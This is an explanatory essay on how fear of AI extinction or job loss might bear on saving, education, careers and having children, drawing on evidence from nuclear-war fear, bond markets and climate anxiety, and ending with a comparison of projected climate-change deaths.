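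Suppose a woman of 30 will earn the same pay until 65 and live to 85 unless AI kills her first. Her savings earn 3%, she has no other pension, and she can't borrow. Without AI risk, she would want to spend the same amount every year. If an extra dollar does her half as much good when she spends twice as much, the rule gives these plans:

| Risk of extinction | Chance of reaching 65 | Share of pay saved at 30 | Savings at 65, in years of pay |
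|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20% | 12.3 |
| 1% a year for ten years, then none | 90% | 13% | 12.1 |
| 1% a year for life | 70% | 3% | 9.6 |
| 7% a year for ten years, then none | 48% | Nothing until 36 | 11.2 |
| 7% a year for life | 8% | Nothing until 54 | 3.9 |

A risk of 1% a year is close to Hubinger's estimate, and 7% a year gives a 52% chance of extinction within ten years, which is close to Soares's. In the table, the length of the dangerous period matters about as much as the yearly risk. If the danger ends after ten years, even someone who agrees with Soares should start saving again at 36 and retire with nearly as much as everyone else. If the danger never ends, she should save very little. If she lives to 84 anyway, she would have about 11% of her old pay to spend that year.

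An employer's contribution can change the answer. If the employer matches every dollar, the money doubles at once. At a 3% return, a 7% yearly risk would take about 16 years to cancel that gain.

### Which futures leave money useful?

*Rational retirement plans*, an essay for people in their twenties to forties, argues that superintelligence will probably arrive within 20 years and make saving for retirement pointless. Either it will kill everyone, or technology will make each dollar buy so much happiness that an extra one hardly matters. *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, by Quiroz-Gutierrez, reports Musk's more optimistic view that AI will create such abundance that retirement savings "won't matter".

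As a shortcut, people who accept this sometimes multiply their usual savings rate by their estimate of the chance that transformative AI will *not* arrive before they retire. Someone who puts that chance at 40% would save 8% of their pay instead of 20%.

The shortcut leaves out the possibility that AI takes a person's job and nobody shares the proceeds. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world where AI does the work and the income goes to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so everyone has a reason to build up wealth before then. Under the paper's baseline assumptions, this competition pushes one-year interest rates to between 10 and 16%, compared with about 3% without it. The result depends on wealth buying control of AI, which a government could prevent by taxing or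 nationalising the companies.

A milder version of the same split may already exist. *AI's entry-level hiring nightmare is another gift to boomers' retirement plans* (Gioino, 2026) describes how AI is raising the value of parents' retirement accounts while it may be keeping their 23-year-old children out of a first job.

Two people can agree about the risk of extinction and still disagree about whether to save. Suppose both see a 10% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of a normal future. The first also sees a 20% chance of losing her wages for good and a 20% chance of abundance. A dollar of savings would be worth three times as much to her if she lost her wages as in a normal future, and nothing after extinction or in abundance. On average, a saved dollar is worth 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1 times its normal value, so she should save slightly more than if she ignored AI. The second sees a 5% chance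 of wage loss and a 35% chance of abundance. For him, the average is 0.5 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.65, so he should save less.

A longer life would also require more money. If the woman of 30 expected to live to 105 and still retire at 65, she should save 28% of her pay instead of 20%. An AI that could extend her life that far might also keep her fit for work, but there might no longer be jobs for her to do.

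Chow and colleagues list several reasons why buying shares in AI companies might fail as a hedge against losing one's wages. The company that succeeds might be private, or the state might seize it. Rapid growth would raise interest rates as well as profits, and higher interest rates reduce what future profits are worth today. A broad fund deals with some of these problems. In *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, Schrager (2026) describes being optimistic about AI and holding an index fund for that reason. Schrager argues that people should save to hedge against an uncertain future, and that nobody, including Musk, knows what that future will be.

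Most people who have commented agree with her. Briefly's *Do you trust AI enough to stop saving for retirement?* reports that seven experts on AI and personal finance told Business Insider that people should keep up their retirement contributions. About 94% of the roughly 200 newsletter readers who answered the same outlet's question agreed, though they chose to reply, and readers of a business newsletter are probably keener on saving than most people. Even on LessWrong, the first two replies to Annapurna's (2026) November post, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, were against stopping. One pointed out that someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the 20% chance that they have their whole life ahead of them.

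### Did the fear of nuclear war reduce saving?

Nobody has yet measured whether people who fear AI save less, but during the Cold War economists studied whether people who feared war did. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was at least 50%. Taken literally, a 50% chance over ten years is a risk of about 7% a year, the same as in the lower rows of the savings table.

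The economist Joel Slemrod suspected that the threat of nuclear war makes people less willing to postpone spending. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), he added measures of the perceived threat to a standard equation that predicts the American saving rate. Measures used in this line of research include opinion polls and the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moves closer to midnight when it thinks disaster is nearer. In an earlier version, *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982), he found a large effect in every test but did not treat the tests as conclusive. The data covered only one country and a few decades, so anything else that changed at the same time as the threat could have caused the pattern.

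In *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, Slemrod (1990) compared nineteen rich countries between 1981 and 1984. A 10 percent increase in the share of people who thought a world war was likely was associated with a net private saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower. That is suspiciously large for such a small difference in opinion. Slemrod controlled for other known influences on saving, but nineteen countries are too few to rule out unknown ones.

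The third approach was to ask individuals. Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who feared nuclear war more were less likely to be saving at all, and planned to save less, even after allowing for their income, age and psychological traits. This is better evidence because it links the fear and the behaviour in the same person, but gloomy people may save less for reasons that no questionnaire picks up. (Chow and colleagues' 2023 draft gives some of these results the wrong way round, as if fear had increased saving.)

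Studies of illness come closer to showing cause and effect. Chow and colleagues describe research in Malawi, where a new AIDS treatment reached some areas before others. As life expectancy rose, people saved more and spent more on education. When researchers in another Malawian study corrected people's overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live, those people invested more in farming and livestock. So people seem to respond to their expected lifespan as the savings rule predicts. Believing in an AI risk could have a stronger effect, because extinction, unlike a disease, leaves no family to use the savings. It could also have a weaker one, because people find it easier to believe a diagnosis than a forecast.

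More general pessimism has similar effects on what people tell pollsters. Fortune (2022) reported that 45% of workers aged 18 to 35 saw no point in saving for retirement "until things return to normal". They were thinking about the pandemic, inflation, climate change and the war in Ukraine, and most had probably never worried about AI.

### What interest rates imply about AI

If enough investors expected extinction, they would stop lending, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest. Investors who expected explosive growth would also lend less, because they would expect to be rich soon and would rather spend now. Chow and colleagues therefore argue that real interest rates (rates after inflation) show whether investors expect transformative AI.

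Their simplest formula for the real interest rate is *r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*, where *ρ* is impatience plus the yearly risk of extinction, *g* is the growth of spending, and *σ* is how willing people are to shift spending between years. If *ρ* is 1% and *σ* is 1, growth of 1% a year gives a rate of 2%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. If growth stayed at 1% but the yearly risk of extinction rose by 7 percentage points, the rate would be about 9%.

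Rates on 30- to 50-year loans were far lower than that when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or the market was badly wrong about it. If transformative AI is unlikely for decades, people have a reason to keep saving as normal. If the market is wrong, they have a reason to borrow at its low rate and spend the money before the catastrophe, but anyone who did that and survived would have to repay the debt.

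The main objection is that growth can mean better goods as well as more of them. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (Decker 2025) gives the example of televisions, which have become both cheaper and much better. If AI makes future goods so good that a dollar brings more pleasure than it does today, people will want to save more, and interest rates could fall as AGI approaches. Chow and colleagues concede that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates. They add that a risk of extinction would still push rates up, so the objection weakens only the part of their argument that assumes a good future.

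Bond prices have moved in the direction Decker suggested. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied American government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around releases after which forecasters on the site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

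Investors therefore seem to take transformative AI seriously, but it is unclear what they expect from it. They may have come to expect slower growth in spending, or a *lower* chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or limitless abundance. Or the news may have shifted wealth to rich households, who save more and buy more bonds. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data, so savers can't get a usable estimate of extinction risk from the bond market.

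### Is a degree still worth starting?

Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023 and left because she feared AGI would kill her before she graduated. Futurism's *AGI In the Sky* quotes her as expecting extinction in "a large majority of the scenarios". A student facing a 1% yearly risk would have a 96% chance of surviving a four-year degree, and at a 7% yearly risk the chance would be 75%. Fear of dying before graduation is a weak reason to leave unless the student expects a catastrophe even sooner than Soares does. Blair had a better reason in the chance to help reduce the risk, which she now does with the Center for AI Safety.

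Most of a degree's financial value comes long after graduation, so a risk that lasts for decades matters more. Say an 18-year-old can either start work now or study for four years without pay and then earn 50% more than a non-graduate until 65. At 3% interest and with no fees, the degree costs 3.8 years of a non-graduate's pay in today's money and brings in 11. With a lifelong extinction risk of 1% a year, it still brings in 9. With an extinction risk of 7% a year, the cost and the gain are both about 3.5 years' pay. Only students who think extinction is very likely should therefore expect it to make the degree lose them money, though fees would lower the threshold.

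Automation is a greater threat to the investment. In the same example, the graduate has to earn the higher pay for about ten years to recover the cost, so someone who enrols in 2027 would break even in 2041. That is a year before the date by which AI Impacts' respondents gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task. In Briefly's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, Jurkovic argues that if AI is going to automate a career by the end of the decade, every year at college is a year taken from a short career.

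His argument works only if the student can get a good job without the degree. If AI is taking entry-level work first, as Gioino's 23-year-old suggests, a student who leaves at 19 without a qualification competes for the jobs that are disappearing fastest. It is still uncertain whether AI is causing the decline in entry-level jobs, since employers also hire fewer young people when they are cautious about the economy. Leaving is less risky for a student with a firm job offer or a place on an AI safety project.

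People who expect a short life give up education. Chow and colleagues cite a study of people at risk of Huntington's disease, in which those who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A student who leaves college over AI gives up the same thing on much weaker evidence than a nearly certain test result. It is unknown whether many students will leave. Horn, an editor of the journal Education Next, finds both students and parents anxious about AI but calls its effect on college enrolment "anyone's guess".

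Parents of younger children have to prepare them for a labour market that nobody can predict. In *The Techno Optimist's Guide to Future-Proofing Your Child*, Wallace (2025) interviewed Julia Wise, whose three children were then 4, 9 and 11. The families around her still expect good schools to lead to a good college, a career and a nice life. Wise imagines several futures for her children, including one in which nobody needs to work and everyone receives a basic income, and another in which AI does most jobs and people have only marginal roles. She also worries that her children might become attached to an emotionally expressive AI. Friendship, health and the ability to learn something difficult would help a child in any of these futures, while years of training for one profession would help mainly in a future like the present.

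### Changing a career

Rogelberg (2026), in *More tech workers are retiring early*, reports that some older workers have left work altogether because they don't want to deal with the changes AI is making to their jobs. Leaving early can make sense for someone with plenty of savings, but it brings on the loss of wages that a hedge would protect against, and it uses up the savings sooner.

A younger worker who expects AI to take their job in 2032 has a reason to work and save more now, because the years until then are their last chance to earn at the present rate. Someone who expects everyone to die in 2032 might instead work less and see more of their family. It therefore makes sense for a worker to decide which outcome they expect before resigning.

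It also helps to ask how hard the change would be to undo. Someone who took an evening course or a few months' leave would lose little if AI progress stalled. Leaving medical training halfway through would be harder to reverse, because the place may be gone in five years and the skills would fade. Saving too much is easier to correct than saving too little, because people can spend their savings later but can't recover money they have already spent. In many countries, they can also withdraw money from a retirement account early if they pay some tax.

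A 30-year-old can recover even from a ten-year pause in saving. In the savings example, a woman who saves nothing until 40 can spend all her pay in her thirties instead of 80% of it. If no catastrophe comes, she can spend 71% of her pay from 40 on, instead of 80%. If she plans for a 1% yearly risk that ends after ten years, she can spend 87% at 30, falling to 80% at 39, and still have 79% for the rest of her life. That plan reduces her later spending only slightly if no catastrophe comes, and lets her enjoy some of the money beforehand if one does. Nobody can tell whether the risk is nearer 1% or 30%, so a plan that does tolerably well across that range is better than one that is ideal for a single date.

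### What failed predictions cost the people who believed them

Harold Camping, a Californian radio preacher, announced that Judgement Day would fall on 21 May 2011. Some of his followers left their jobs. Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired transit worker in New York, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements to warn others. When nothing happened, Camping moved the date to October. The following year he admitted that he had been wrong to set a date, but his followers did not get their money back.

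Camping derived a date from the Bible and called it certain, while the AI forecasters Hubinger and Soares give probabilities and describe how the disaster could happen. Camping's failure is no evidence about whether AI is dangerous, but it does show the harm in acting on a predicted date as though it were certain. A follower who had given Camping a 10% chance of being right would have had no reason to empty a bank account.

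One of the LessWrong commenters preferred to compare AI with the year 2000 bug, which many people feared would crash the world's computers. He thought the bug could have done serious harm but didn't because software engineers worked hard to fix it. If warnings about AI also lead people to prevent a disaster, those who spent their savings because they expected one will be left poorer.

The fear of nuclear war in 1983 is a closer parallel than either. The danger was real, serious people worried about it, and half of Americans thought there was at least an even chance of a world war within ten years. Someone who was 30 that year turned 73 in 2026. Under the assumptions of the savings example, if they had stopped saving in 1983 and started again in 1993, they would have had about 12% less to spend in every year since.

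## What did fear of climate change do to decisions about children?

Some people decided against having children because of climate change long before anyone did so because of AI. Researchers have followed people with environmental worries long enough to see how many went on to have children, but it is too early to do the same for people who fear AI.

Some people hesitate to have children because they fear that a warming world will make the child suffer, and others because they fear that the child will add to the warming. Schneider-Mayerson and Leong surveyed 607 Americans aged 27 to 45 for a study published in 2020. *Are environmental concerns deterring people from having children?* (Powdthavee, Oswald and Lockwood, 2024) reports that 96% of them were very or extremely concerned about the wellbeing of the children they had or might have, and that about 60% were that concerned about the carbon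 footprint of having children.

Some parents fear for their child's future because of AI, much as others do because of climate change. The New Republic's *Is It Cruel to Have Kids in the Era of Climate Change?* asks what purpose a life could have if a collective downfall is already unavoidable, and parents who expect superintelligence soon ask much the same question. The worry about a child's emissions has almost no equivalent in the AI debate, because one more baby doesn't make superintelligence more likely or more dangerous. The closest equivalent is the time that raising a child takes from work on AI risk, which concerns only the few people who do that work.

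### What people say they will do

*Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, a thousand in each of ten countries. Asked whether climate change made them think "I am hesitant to have children", 39% said yes. The share ranged from 23% in Nigeria to 48% in Brazil, and was 36% in the United States and 38% in the United Kingdom.

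"Hesitant" can mean anything from a passing doubt to a firm decision. In the same survey, 56% said climate change made them think humanity is doomed, so at least one respondent in six thought this without saying they were hesitant to have children. Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no questions can exaggerate agreement, though they think the option "prefer not to say" helped. Avaaz, a campaign group, paid for the survey but had no part in the analysis, and respondents didn't know the topic when they agreed to take part.

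Other surveys usually link worry about climate change with reluctance to have children. *Climate change, mental health, and reproductive decision-making* (Dillarstone, Brown and Flores, 2023) reviewed thirteen studies and found that people with stronger climate concerns generally wanted children less. A summary by Stanford Global Health (2023) lists concerns about the child's future, the child's emissions and meeting a family's needs in a harsher climate, along with environmental politics.

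The link between climate anxiety and decisions about children is sometimes weak. *The association between women’s climate change anxiety, awareness of maternal–fetal health impacts* found only a weak relationship between such anxiety and wanting to avoid pregnancy. In British Columbia, *The role of climate change anxiety in shaping childrearing intentions* found that people anxious about the climate were more likely to be unsure about having children or to plan on having none. Political orientation accounted for some of this connection, since people on the left tend to worry more about the climate and also tend to want fewer children for other reasons.

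A study of Finland, Estonia and Sweden found that strong climate concern was linked mainly to childless people wanting no children, and much less to people wanting a smaller family. Population Europe's description of the study adds that a stated choice to have no children almost perfectly predicts having none. So a firm "no" deserves more weight than the hesitation that Hickman and colleagues measured. But it doesn't show that climate change was the cause, since someone who never much wanted children may find the climate an easier reason to give to relatives.

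### Were fewer children born?

Powdthavee and colleagues used a large annual British survey to follow 1,972 childless people. Six years later, about 24% had a child. They measured environmentalism partly by habits, such as switching off lights, walking short distances and taking fewer flights. People whose habits were one standard deviation greener than average were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to have had a child.

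Their most quoted result is that people with no interest in green behaviour are about 50% more likely to have a child than deeply committed environmentalists. The estimated chance is 29% for people two standard deviations below the average in commitment to green behaviour, and 19% for people two standard deviations above it. Only 58 people in the sample were that far from the average in either direction.

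Powdthavee and colleagues also measured opinions, including whether people expected a major environmental disaster soon, but these opinions did not reliably predict births. This is evidence against the idea that fear for the child keeps people childless, because people who expect a disaster should then have fewer children whatever their green habits. Green habits may instead be more common among people whose way of life leads them to have children later or not at all, for example because they value independence.

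Six years is too short to tell whether people are postponing children or deciding not to have them. *Do Environmentalists Forgo Parenthood?*, a preprint, followed about 20,000 people in the same British survey from 2009 to 2022. The gap in parenthood between more and less environmentalist people widened from age 25 to 35 and then narrowed by age 42, which looks more like postponement. Some of those who waited probably had fewer children than they wanted, because fertility falls quickly in the late thirties.

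A German national survey has asked people about their environmental concerns every year since 1984, the longest such record. *Too Worried about the Environment to Have Children?* (Peters, Striessnig and colleagues, 2023) followed 833 respondents to age 40. Those who had been very concerned between 16 and 23 were about as likely as the others to have become parents. A larger sample of 6,730 people also showed no significant link overall.

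People born before 1970 were an exception. Among them, the very concerned had first children at a rate about 27% lower than their less concerned peers. This generation grew up with acid rain, dying forests and Chernobyl. About 60% of them were very concerned between the ages of 18 and 25, but only about 20% at 35. Someone who put off having a child at 22 out of fear may well have stopped being afraid while there was still time to have one.

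Most people in Sweden think environmental considerations *should* influence decisions about children, but *Attitudes towards childbearing, population, and the environment* (Jylhä, Kolk and Fairbrother, 2025) found no clear evidence that they do.

Weychert, Vignoli and colleagues (2026), in *Climate change narratives and first birth in the UK*, tested whether frightening news affects first births by comparing monthly climate coverage in The Guardian and The Sun with first births in the British survey. Heavy coverage went with fewer first births only among people who said they wanted to do more for the environment. The response didn't differ between people on the left and right, or between people who did and didn't expect climate change to affect the country in the long term. The result is preliminary, and because the study tested several groups, the effect in one of them may be due to chance.

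Samples of this size could still miss a small effect. Most of the people Hickman and colleagues surveyed in 2021 are also too young for anyone to know how many children they will have.

### Does uncertainty itself lower birth rates?

Climate worry may matter mainly as one of many reasons people feel that the future is unpredictable. The Straits Times' *Why so few babies?* argues that this feeling is the overlooked cause of falling birth rates. Births in the Nordic countries fell after the 2008 financial crisis and kept falling as their economies recovered, even though family benefits remained generous. American births have fallen by about 23% since 2007.

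The article describes Raleigh Rivera and her husband, who had stable jobs and had spent five years planning for a baby. They meant to move in 2025 from Los Angeles to Minneapolis, where they could afford a house. Then fires destroyed parts of Los Angeles, smoke from Canadian wildfires reached her parents in Minnesota, and Rivera began to worry about racial profiling and unvaccinated classmates. The couple put their plans on hold. No single fear explains their decision, so a survey that asked only about climate change would have missed some of their reasons.

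Daniele Vignoli, a demographer at the University of Florence and one of Weychert's co-authors, thinks people who can't put probabilities on the future decide by imagining it. In one of his studies, whether people thought they could find another job at similar pay influenced the decision to become a parent as much as the security of their current job. Chiara Ludovica Comolli of the University of Bologna found that births fell, especially among highly educated women, in Swedish towns where a radical right-wing party was gaining support.

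These findings are more convincing than the claim that uncertainty explains the worldwide decline in births. The baby boom of the 1950s happened under the threat of nuclear war, so a frightening future doesn't always reduce births. The Straits Times suggests that today's crises are more connected and that constant news makes them harder to escape. That may be true, but a theory is very hard to test when its causes include wars, house prices, elections and the weather.

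The article includes AI as a source of uncertainty. If Vignoli is right, AI could reduce births among people who have never thought about extinction, because they can't tell whether their job will exist in five years. This effect could be larger than that of fear of extinction, since far more people fear for their jobs.

### The carbon footprint of a child

The emissions argument relies heavily on *Reproduction and the carbon legacies of individuals* (2009), by Paul Murtaugh and Michael Schlax of Oregon State University. They assigned each parent half of a child's lifetime emissions, a quarter of each grandchild's, an eighth of each great-grandchild's, and so on. If emissions per person stayed constant, each child would add about 9,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide to an average American woman's total, or 5.7 times her own lifetime emissions.

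A simplified version shows where the 5.7 comes from. Suppose everyone emits the same amount, *E*, over a lifetime, and every woman has *n* children. The charge to one parent for one child is then:

½*E* × (1 + *n*/2 + (*n*/2)² + …) = ½*E* ÷ (1 − *n*/2)

With 1.85 children per woman, this comes to 6.7 × *E*, which is close to the published figure. The child's own emissions account for 0.5 × *E*, so more than 90% of the total comes from grandchildren and later descendants, most of whom would live in the next century or later.

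In *The climate mitigation gap* (2017), Seth Wynes and Kimberly Nicholas divided the total by the parent's lifespan to get a yearly figure. For an American who lives to 80, 9,400 tonnes is about 118 tonnes a year. They averaged this with lower figures for Russia and Japan to get 58.6 tonnes. Newspapers and magazines then compared that number with the savings from everyday choices. Prospect, for example, lists 58 tonnes a year for having one child fewer, 2.4 for living without a car and 0.82 for a plant-based diet.

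The estimate of 58 tonnes a year for having a child counts the emissions of many generations within one parent's lifetime, and it assumes that those generations will go on burning fuel as people did in the 2000s. A reader could easily mistake it for what one child emits in a year, but the average American emits about 14 tonnes.

Murtaugh and Schlax also calculated an optimistic case, in which emissions per person fall to half a tonne a year by 2100. The last row of the table illustrates the case of a child born in 2027 if American emissions fall steadily from 14 tonnes per person to zero in 2070.

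| Emissions per person in the United States | Charge to one parent for one child | Per year of an 80-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Stay constant | 9,400 tonnes | 118 tonnes |
| Fall to 0.5 tonnes by 2100 | 562 tonnes | 7 tonnes |
| Fall from 14 tonnes to zero by 2070 | about 160 tonnes | 2 tonnes |

In the last case, having a child affects the climate about as much as running a car. Nobody can be sure that emissions will fall so fast, but the differences between the rows show that the effect depends more on energy policy than on the decision to have a baby.

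The method also counts the same emissions more than once. It counts the emissions from a man's driving in full for him, again in full for his two parents combined, and again for his four grandparents. That may be acceptable for measuring the consequences of a birth, but it makes the comparison with living without a car misleading, because the car figure includes only the driver's own emissions.

### Would a smaller population slow warming?

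*Is Less Really More?* (2025), by Mark Budolfson, Michael Geruso, Dean Spears and colleagues, tests whether millions of smaller families would reduce warming, even if one would make no difference. It compares a future in which the world's population peaks and then shrinks with one in which it keeps growing for two more centuries. By 2200 the populations differ by billions of people, but the temperatures differ by less than a tenth of a degree.

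A fall in births has most of its effect on population decades later, when each person should be emitting far less. If births fell by a tenth everywhere in 2027 and stayed at that level, there would be about 13 million fewer babies a year. By 2052 the world would have about 330 million fewer people, all of them under 25. That is about 3.4% of the population, and the average reduction over the 25 years would be less than 2%.

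Budolfson and colleagues found that this holds even under pessimistic assumptions about climate policy. It would not hold if emissions per person never fell. They also estimate that a smaller population would produce fewer inventions and so grow richer more slowly. That claim is more disputable. One commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten doubted that more people would mean better climate technology, because he thought the world lacks investment and determination, not ideas.

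### Rieder's case for small families and Alexander's reply

Travis Rieder, a bioethicist at Johns Hopkins University, made the best-known moral case for having fewer children in *Toward a Small Family Ethic* (2016). He accepts that one child makes no measurable difference to the climate, but argues that people can still have a reason not to contribute to a great harm. He also argues that families in rich countries already use more than their fair share of what the atmosphere can absorb. He doesn't conclude that everyone should remain childless, because raising a child is central to many people's lives. He has one child himself.

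He answers the complaint about double counting by arguing that responsibility doesn't have to add up to 100%. If someone frees a murderer from prison knowing that the murderer will kill again, both are responsible for the next death, and blaming one doesn't reduce the blame on the other. But this shows only that parents *can* share responsibility for what their children do. A child who grows up in a country with clean energy may do little harm for the parents to be responsible for.

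Falling emissions do less to weaken Rieder's fairness argument, because rich families are using more than their share now. That argument also best supports having a small family rather than no children, since a first child gives parents most of what they want from parenthood, and a fourth adds about as much carbon as the first.

In *Please Don't Give Up On Having Kids Because Of Climate Change* (2021), the blogger Scott Alexander expects a child born in a rich country to have a life about as good as their parents', and much better than most lives in history. He says parents who feel responsible for a child's emissions can pay to offset them. He also thinks that if people who care about the climate have no children, fewer voters in the next generation will share their concern.

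Some readers found the point about voters distasteful, and one objected to having children as "ideological minions". The New Republic similarly criticizes both sides, arguing that anyone who decides by counting a child's votes or emissions is treating the child as a means to an end. The reader who complained of "minions" also asked whether someone who put the time and money a child requires into persuasion couldn't change at least one person's mind about climate change. Someone defending the post agreed that spending all that time on climate activism would be better than having children, but doubted that the people the post addressed were planning to do that.

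Alexander is persuasive about children in rich countries. His argument is much less persuasive for a couple in a place that is already dangerously hot, and it isn't an answer to Rieder's point about fairness. But the emissions argument is too weak to show that people who want a child must go without one, especially where emissions are falling.

### What carries over to AI

The climate evidence suggests that if 39% of young people told a pollster they were hesitant to have children because of AI, births would fall by far less than 39%, and the drop might not be detectable. Any effect would probably be concentrated among people who have organised their lives around the danger, as Krueger and Kokotajlo have, and much of it might come from people delaying children rather than forgoing them.

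Fears also change faster than people expect. In 2019, The New Republic wrote that humanity had 12 years left to prevent a level of warming that would impoverish and displace millions, and asked what would become of children born if the world missed that deadline. Warming has continued, but the worst emissions scenarios of that period now look less likely. Forecasts can also get worse. AI researchers, for example, have moved up their estimates of when machines will outperform people. Forecasts will probably be revised again before a couple is too old to have a child, but the changes may not be reassuring.

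One young woman interviewed for *Pregnancy intentions of young women in Canada* had decided against children because of climate change alone, but said she might reconsider if governments around the world adopted and enforced new climate policies. Someone who fears AI could set a similar condition, but it would be harder to check because researchers don't agree on what would show that AI had become safe. For climate change, anyone can follow emissions and temperatures from year to year.

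Climate change and AI risk differ most clearly in what parents can do to protect their child. Climate change does its damage gradually, and much more severely in some places than others, so parents with money can move away from a flood plain, insulate a house or pay for cooling. This protection is only partial, as Rivera found when the smoke reached Minnesota, and it is least available to families in the poorest and hottest countries. But many parents can reduce the risk to their own child without waiting for a global solution. Savings could also protect a child if AI took the parents' jobs, though neither money nor moving to another country would protect the child from human extinction.

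## Which threatens more people, AI or climate change?

Climate change is already killing people and will make life worse for billions, but it is very unlikely to kill everyone. An AI catastrophe may never happen, but if it did, it could kill everyone. Ranking the two means comparing a large harm that is nearly certain with an even larger one whose probability nobody knows.

### How much warming to expect

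From January to September 2026, the world was about 1.47°C warmer than before industrialisation, according to the World Meteorological Organization's press release *State of the climate in 2026 gives new meaning to phrase* (2026). Single years vary around the long-term trend, and 2026 has a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific. Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century* puts the warming so far at roughly 1.4°C. Climate Action Tracker, a group that monitors governments' climate policies, expects the long-term average to pass 1.5°C around 2030 (*Warming Projections Global Update*, 2026).

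The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes a forecast every year in its Emissions Gap Report. The table compares UNEP's latest figures, as reported in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), with Climate Action Tracker's.

| If governments … | Warming by 2100, UNEP | Warming by 2100, Climate Action Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| continue their present policies | 2.8°C | 2.7°C (range 2.2 to 3.4°C) |
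| meet their pledges for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| also meet their long-term targets | 2.1°C | 2.1°C |

UNEP uses some of Climate Action Tracker's data, so the close agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Under present policies, temperatures would keep rising after 2100.

Many older studies assumed warming of 4°C or more by the end of the century. Emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 but have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Warming of 4°C is now outside Climate Action Tracker's range for current policies, but some of the most widely quoted death tolls are still based on warming of 4°C or more.

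### How many people would warming kill?

Extreme heat killed tens of thousands of Europeans in 2026. The New Indian Express' *2026 to be one of four warmest years on record* (2026) reports the WMO's preliminary count of more than 30,000 excess deaths (deaths above the normal number). Climate Action Tracker gives more than 50,000. Some of these people would have died in a hot summer without global warming, so neither figure measures the effect of climate change alone.

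*The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, 2021) projects deaths from climate change through 2100, and it is the projection people most often compare with AI risk. Bressler surveyed 100 studies of how warming changes death rates and found three that were good enough to support a global estimate. He added the result to DICE, William Nordhaus's economic model of climate change. In the model's baseline, the world warms by 4.1°C by 2100, and 83 million more people die between 2020 and 2100 than would have died without climate change. If the world stops emitting carbon by 2050 and warming reaches only 2.4°C, the additional deaths total 9 million.

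The baseline is hotter than anything in Climate Action Tracker's range for present policies, so governments will now probably avoid the warming behind the 83 million figure. A straight line between Bressler's two totals gives 22 million deaths at 2.7°C. His model would probably give fewer, because deaths rise faster as the temperature climbs. It projects about 100,000 extra deaths a year below 2°C of warming and more than four million at 4°C. A reasonable round number for present policies is 20 million deaths.

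Bressler counts only deaths from heat and cold. He leaves out hunger, infectious disease, war and floods for lack of good global projections, and thinks this probably makes his totals too low. His estimate of heat and cold deaths is also very uncertain. At the low end of his range, an extra tonne of carbon dioxide prevents deaths, because milder winters save more people than hotter summers kill. At the high end, it causes three times as many deaths as in his central estimate.

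The effect on death rates would also differ between rich and poor countries. According to *Valuing the global mortality consequences of climate change*, a day with an average temperature above 35°C kills about four more people per million than a mild day does, and a day below −4°C kills about three more. With high emissions, climate change would add 73 deaths a year per 100,000 people worldwide by the end of the century. The death rate would rise by about 107 per 100,000 in today's low-income countries and fall by about 25 per 100,000 in high-income countries. With moderate emissions, the cost of these deaths would be about 84% lower. Bressler relied on an earlier version of this research as one of his three studies, so the paper doesn't independently confirm his figures.

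Parncutt (2019), in *The Human Cost of Anthropogenic Global Warming*, gives a far higher number. He estimates that 2°C of warming will indirectly kill about a billion people (with a range from 300 million to 3 billion) over one to two centuries, mostly through poverty, hunger and disease. Parncutt, a musicologist at the University of Graz, presents this as an order-of-magnitude guess. His estimate amounts to one death for every 1,000 tonnes of carbon, or about 3,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

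Bressler's rate of one death for every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide does not confirm Parncutt's estimate, though it seems to. The rate is for one extra tonne on the way to a very hot world, where a little more heat does the most damage. Multiplying it by all the carbon dioxide in Parncutt's calculation would give more than 800 million deaths, about ten times the total Bressler himself gives for twice as much warming. The gap between their estimates is therefore as large as it first appears, and it arises because Parncutt includes hunger and disease, covers a longer period, and is guessing.

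### Displacement and economic loss

Climate change will force many more people from their homes than it will kill. The World Bank's 2021 report *Groundswell* estimated that between 44 and 216 million people could move within their own countries by 2050 because of water shortages, failing crops and rising seas. It compared where people in six regions of the world would live with and without those changes. The figure depends on future emissions and development, and it excludes people who cross a border or flee a sudden disaster.

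Estimates of economic loss depend mostly on the method. Takakura and colleagues (2019) added up damage sector by sector, including farming, heat deaths, lost working hours, power generation and floods. They estimated a loss of about 2% of world output in 2100 at roughly 2.7°C of warming, and less than 10% at more than 4°C. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015) compared hot and cool years in the same countries and projected a loss of nearly a quarter of world income on a high-emissions path. Both losses are relative to a future without warming, in which economists expect people to be several times richer than today. Even after losing a quarter of that income, the average person would be better off than now, though many people would still be poor.

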